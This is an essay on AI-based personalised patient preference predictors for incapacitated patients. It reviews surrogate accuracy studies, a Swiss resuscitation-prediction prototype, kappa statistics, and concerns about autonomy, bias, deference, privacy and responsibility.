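In April 2026, the team reported in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, that they had still not completed a detailed prototype. Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues describe the closest working system in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss survey respondents to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographics, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the respondents' partners. But because even the demographic model beat the partners, that comparison doesn't show that personal information helped.

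### How well do relatives predict?

In the usual test, patients say what they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates (the people who would decide for them) try to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Other work covers dementia (*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*) and stroke (*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*). *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of Swiss couples.

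| Source | What surrogates predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shalowitz and colleagues | 151 scenarios, mostly about life-saving treatment | 68% |
| *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* | Choices after loss of mental capacity | Median 71%, range 33% to 100% |
| *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* | Four choices after a stroke | 76.5% |
| Meier and colleagues | Partner's wishes about treatment and dying | 35% to 81%, depending on the question |

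In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues summarise, surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help, though one of the dementia studies, with 50 pairs, found higher accuracy after such discussions. Doctors were even less accurate than surrogates. People also tend to overestimate how well they know another person's wishes. More than 80% of the Swiss respondents felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but 27.3% were wrong about resuscitation.

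Raw percentages can make surrogates look better than they are. In one stroke scenario, they correctly predicted whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug in 96% of 200 cases. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" every time would have worked better. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

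The surrogates also said yes 97.5% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement in 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of cases. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore about 0.18. For one of the scenarios about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

The Swiss prototype needs the same check. Meier and colleagues studied 667 people from the same survey programme, and 63.3% of them wanted resuscitation. Predicting "yes" for everyone would therefore be right about 63% of the time, only seven points below the best model. Partners could also answer "no idea". The published averages imply that on resuscitation and one other treatment question, about 54% of partners' answers were right, 29% wrong and 17% "no idea". Excluding the "no idea" answers, about 65% were right. Counting "no idea" as an error therefore favours a model that always guesses.

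Simple rules can also predict patients' wishes as accurately as relatives do. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates 78.4%, in the same scenarios, which were probably easier to predict. Some comparisons judge computers against too low a figure for human accuracy. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025) uses 50% as the typical accuracy of caregivers, well below the figures above.

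A predictor may be more useful alongside a relative than in place of one. Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the relative 68%, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 57% of cases and be right in 83% of those. When they disagree, the predictor will be right only 52% of the time, so its answer should not be decisive. In practice, both would probably be wrong about the same unusual patients, which makes their agreement less informative. A predictor may help more when a patient has nobody to speak for them, because the doctors might otherwise know nothing about that patient's wishes.

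### Why use the person's own record?

One reason to prefer a personal record is accuracy, since a model based on similar people will usually be wrong about someone unusual. The other is respect for autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (P4 is short for the personalised predictor) explains the worry that decisions about a patient should reflect that patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or income. Suppose one method predicts from S's age and education that she would refuse tube feeding, and another predicts the same from a letter in which she described a relative's last months. Even if the methods are equally accurate, only the second draws on reasons S could recognise as her own.

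However, a personalised predictor also depends on other people. A hierarchical model relies on the group average when it has few of someone's own answers, and a language model learns from a huge number of other people before it sees anything about the patient. Starke and Jox warn that a language model could default to the most common view in its training data. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control this through fine-tuning, for example by changing how much of the model they retrain. A designer could test for the problem by reversing what a patient's record says about tube feeding. If the prediction barely changes, it isn't really based on the patient's own values.

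In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin points to the simpler approach of giving people very strong incentives to write advance directives (instructions for their future care). Earp and colleagues answer that decades of promoting advance planning have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that such planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. These are good reasons to try something else as well, but the limited success of ordinary promotion doesn't show that very strong incentives would fail.

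### New reasons and old prejudices

A record can't contain reasons that the person has yet to consider. Some people in the kidney interviews changed their minds while explaining their views, and a model fitted to their earlier answers would have counted the change as a mistake. According to Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that moral advice has requirements that AI cannot meet. Taking someone's word for what is right is more troubling than taking a financial adviser's word for which loan is cheaper.

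A model of the user's own judgments avoids part of this objection, because it only predicts what the user would have said before. That prediction can be a useful reminder, but it isn't a reason to reject a new argument. An adviser should therefore ask what is different about the current case and treat a good answer as new evidence about the user's standards.

Critics of using a model as a patient's proxy point out that religious insight or love for a family member can transform what someone wants. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also rely on memories, which may be older than the patient's latest messages. This is a fair defence of a proxy, since nobody can ask an unconscious patient for a new judgment. It doesn't apply to a model that advises someone who can still reconsider.

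Records can also preserve prejudices, and an adviser may reinforce them. Suppose a surgeon working alone would choose patient A 60% of the time, partly because of an old prejudice against B. If the adviser recommends A, and the surgeon follows the recommendation half the time and decides independently otherwise, the surgeon will choose A 80% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6). A model refitted to these choices will favour A more strongly, though the surgeon's own view hasn't changed. Designers can prevent this by fitting the model only to choices the surgeon made before seeing its advice.

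Medical records raise a similar problem. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. It predicts that models based on a particular patient's data will do much better than models of groups. But a patient's own record may reflect the same mistrust. Someone may have refused such an order because they feared neglect, not because they wanted every possible treatment.

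The most promising remedy is to let people correct the predictions while they still can. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion from the commentators Ballantyne and Style that the predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to edit and approve. The person could then remove views they no longer hold, though they might not notice their own prejudices.

### Deference and loss of skill

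Distressed relatives may find it hard to go against a precise-looking prediction. Language models make this worse because, as Earp and colleagues concede, their text can sound equally confident whether the evidence is strong or weak. They propose showing how uncertain each prediction is. Critics also worry that relatives who disagree will feel they have to prove the machine wrong. Earp and colleagues respond that doctors already expect families to justify their views, and that explaining a disagreement might reveal when a relative is following their own wishes instead of the patient's.

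In the experiments, false feedback on kidney choices clearly swayed people when it supposedly came from psychologists, but not when it supposedly came from an AI. This gives only limited reassurance, because it suggests that deference depends on how much people trust the source, so a surgeon might rely more heavily on an adviser that has seemed right for years.

Nobody yet knows whether people would also become worse at moral judgment. A surgeon who always consults the adviser first gets less practice at weighing one patient's needs against another's and may find it harder to notice when the adviser is wrong. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of a group of trainees the adviser for a year, then taking it away and comparing how well the two halves handle unfamiliar cases.

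### Who else could use the model?

A personalised predictor may need access to private emails and medical records. Earp and colleagues say that people should ideally give permission in advance and choose which sources to include, and that hospitals could run the predictor on their own computers. For patients who never gave permission, they list several options without saying which is right, including asking a relative, using only public material, and not using a predictor.

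These safeguards protect the raw data better than they prevent misuse of the finished model. Someone with access to a model of a surgeon's judgments could learn that the surgeon gives great weight to whether a patient has young children, then mention one patient's children and leave out another patient's long wait. A relative who wanted treatment to stop could reword a question to the proxy until it gave that answer. Sharadin notes that even politeness and word choice can change a language model's output. A hospital could reduce this risk by fixing the wording of questions and recording every query.

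Institutions could misuse predictions too. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions of patients' preferences to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

### Who is responsible for the decision?

If a family stops treatment because of a wrong prediction, the family, the doctors, the hospital and the developer could all blame one another. Damon Horowitz, a philosopher at Columbia University, argues that businesses shouldn't hand responsibility for ethical decisions to AI, partly because algorithms work with incomplete information, according to Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass*. Earp and colleagues agree that people must remain responsible, and want hospital policies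 to state this.

Keeping people responsible limits some of the claimed benefits of a predictor. One is that relatives would no longer feel the whole decision rests on them, but they can feel that relief only if they rely partly on the prediction. Another critic, Riddle, argues that a predictor avoids human errors such as panic only if clinicians step aside. Earp and colleagues call this a false choice, because a predictor could still help while clinicians stay involved.

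Conitzer also points out that a fixed system can prevent favouritism and bribery, but not if an official reviewing its decisions can overrule them at will. One compromise is to allow overruling only when a large majority of human judges agrees. That might suit a hospital's kidney policy, but it would make little sense for a personal adviser, whose user should be free to ignore its advice.

Surrogates and patients may also disagree about who should control decisions. Of the 26 surrogates, 21 supported preference predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests, not what the patient would have chosen. Patients seem to care less about family control. In research that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% still prioritized involving their family after learning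 that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

Keswani and colleagues found a similar mix of interest and caution in their kidney interviews. Of the 20 participants, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation and 17 urged caution, so at least ten held both views. Some hoped that AI would be impartial or apply rules that experts had chosen. One participant, P3, liked the idea that they could follow a fair computer and "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". Others feared errors, bias against marginalised groups and a loss of empathy. Most recommended that a person make the final decision. The interviewers told participants at the start that they were studying whether and how AI could help, which may have encouraged positive answers. They also asked about AI assisting medical professionals, so the answers don't show whether people would trust a model of their own moral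 judgments.

### Is accuracy enough for trust?

P8 worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank priorities differently. Keswani and colleagues argue that people will trust a model more if it handles the morally relevant facts as they do, and cite research in which people expected AI to justify moral decisions as fully as humans do. This evidence supports the case for process fidelity, but it doesn't show that people who use such a model trust it more, or that they should trust it more.

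Earp and colleagues think critics hold predictors to a higher standard than people. Suppose a daughter knows from a recent conversation that her father would refuse a ventilator, but doesn't know why. Few people would want doctors to ignore her. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either, so it seems unfair to reject an accurate predictor because it can't explain them.

This argument is convincing when the evidence covers the question at hand, as it does for the daughter. But a model usually has to go beyond the questions the person has answered. For example, the linear score for the invented person with a threshold for dependents did well on a broad test but much worse on close cases. Test accuracy is enough for cases like those in the test, but for new kinds of case, a model that follows the person's actual reasoning is more likely to stay accurate. This matters most for an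 unconscious patient, who can't say when the prediction is wrong.

Predictive accuracy may also be the wrong measure. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Schwan, that a proxy should look for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen differently. Their example is someone who would refuse an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. The accuracy studies score how well a proxy predicts choices, so they would count it as an error if the proxy rightly set this fear aside. Someone has to examine the reasons to judge whether setting it aside was right.

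A proxy can give reasons that people can check, even if it doesn't think like the patient. Earp and colleagues imagine a proxy citing a 1990 email in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. John's family can read the email and consider whether he still felt that way decades later. The email would be evidence of his wishes even if it hadn't affected the model's prediction.
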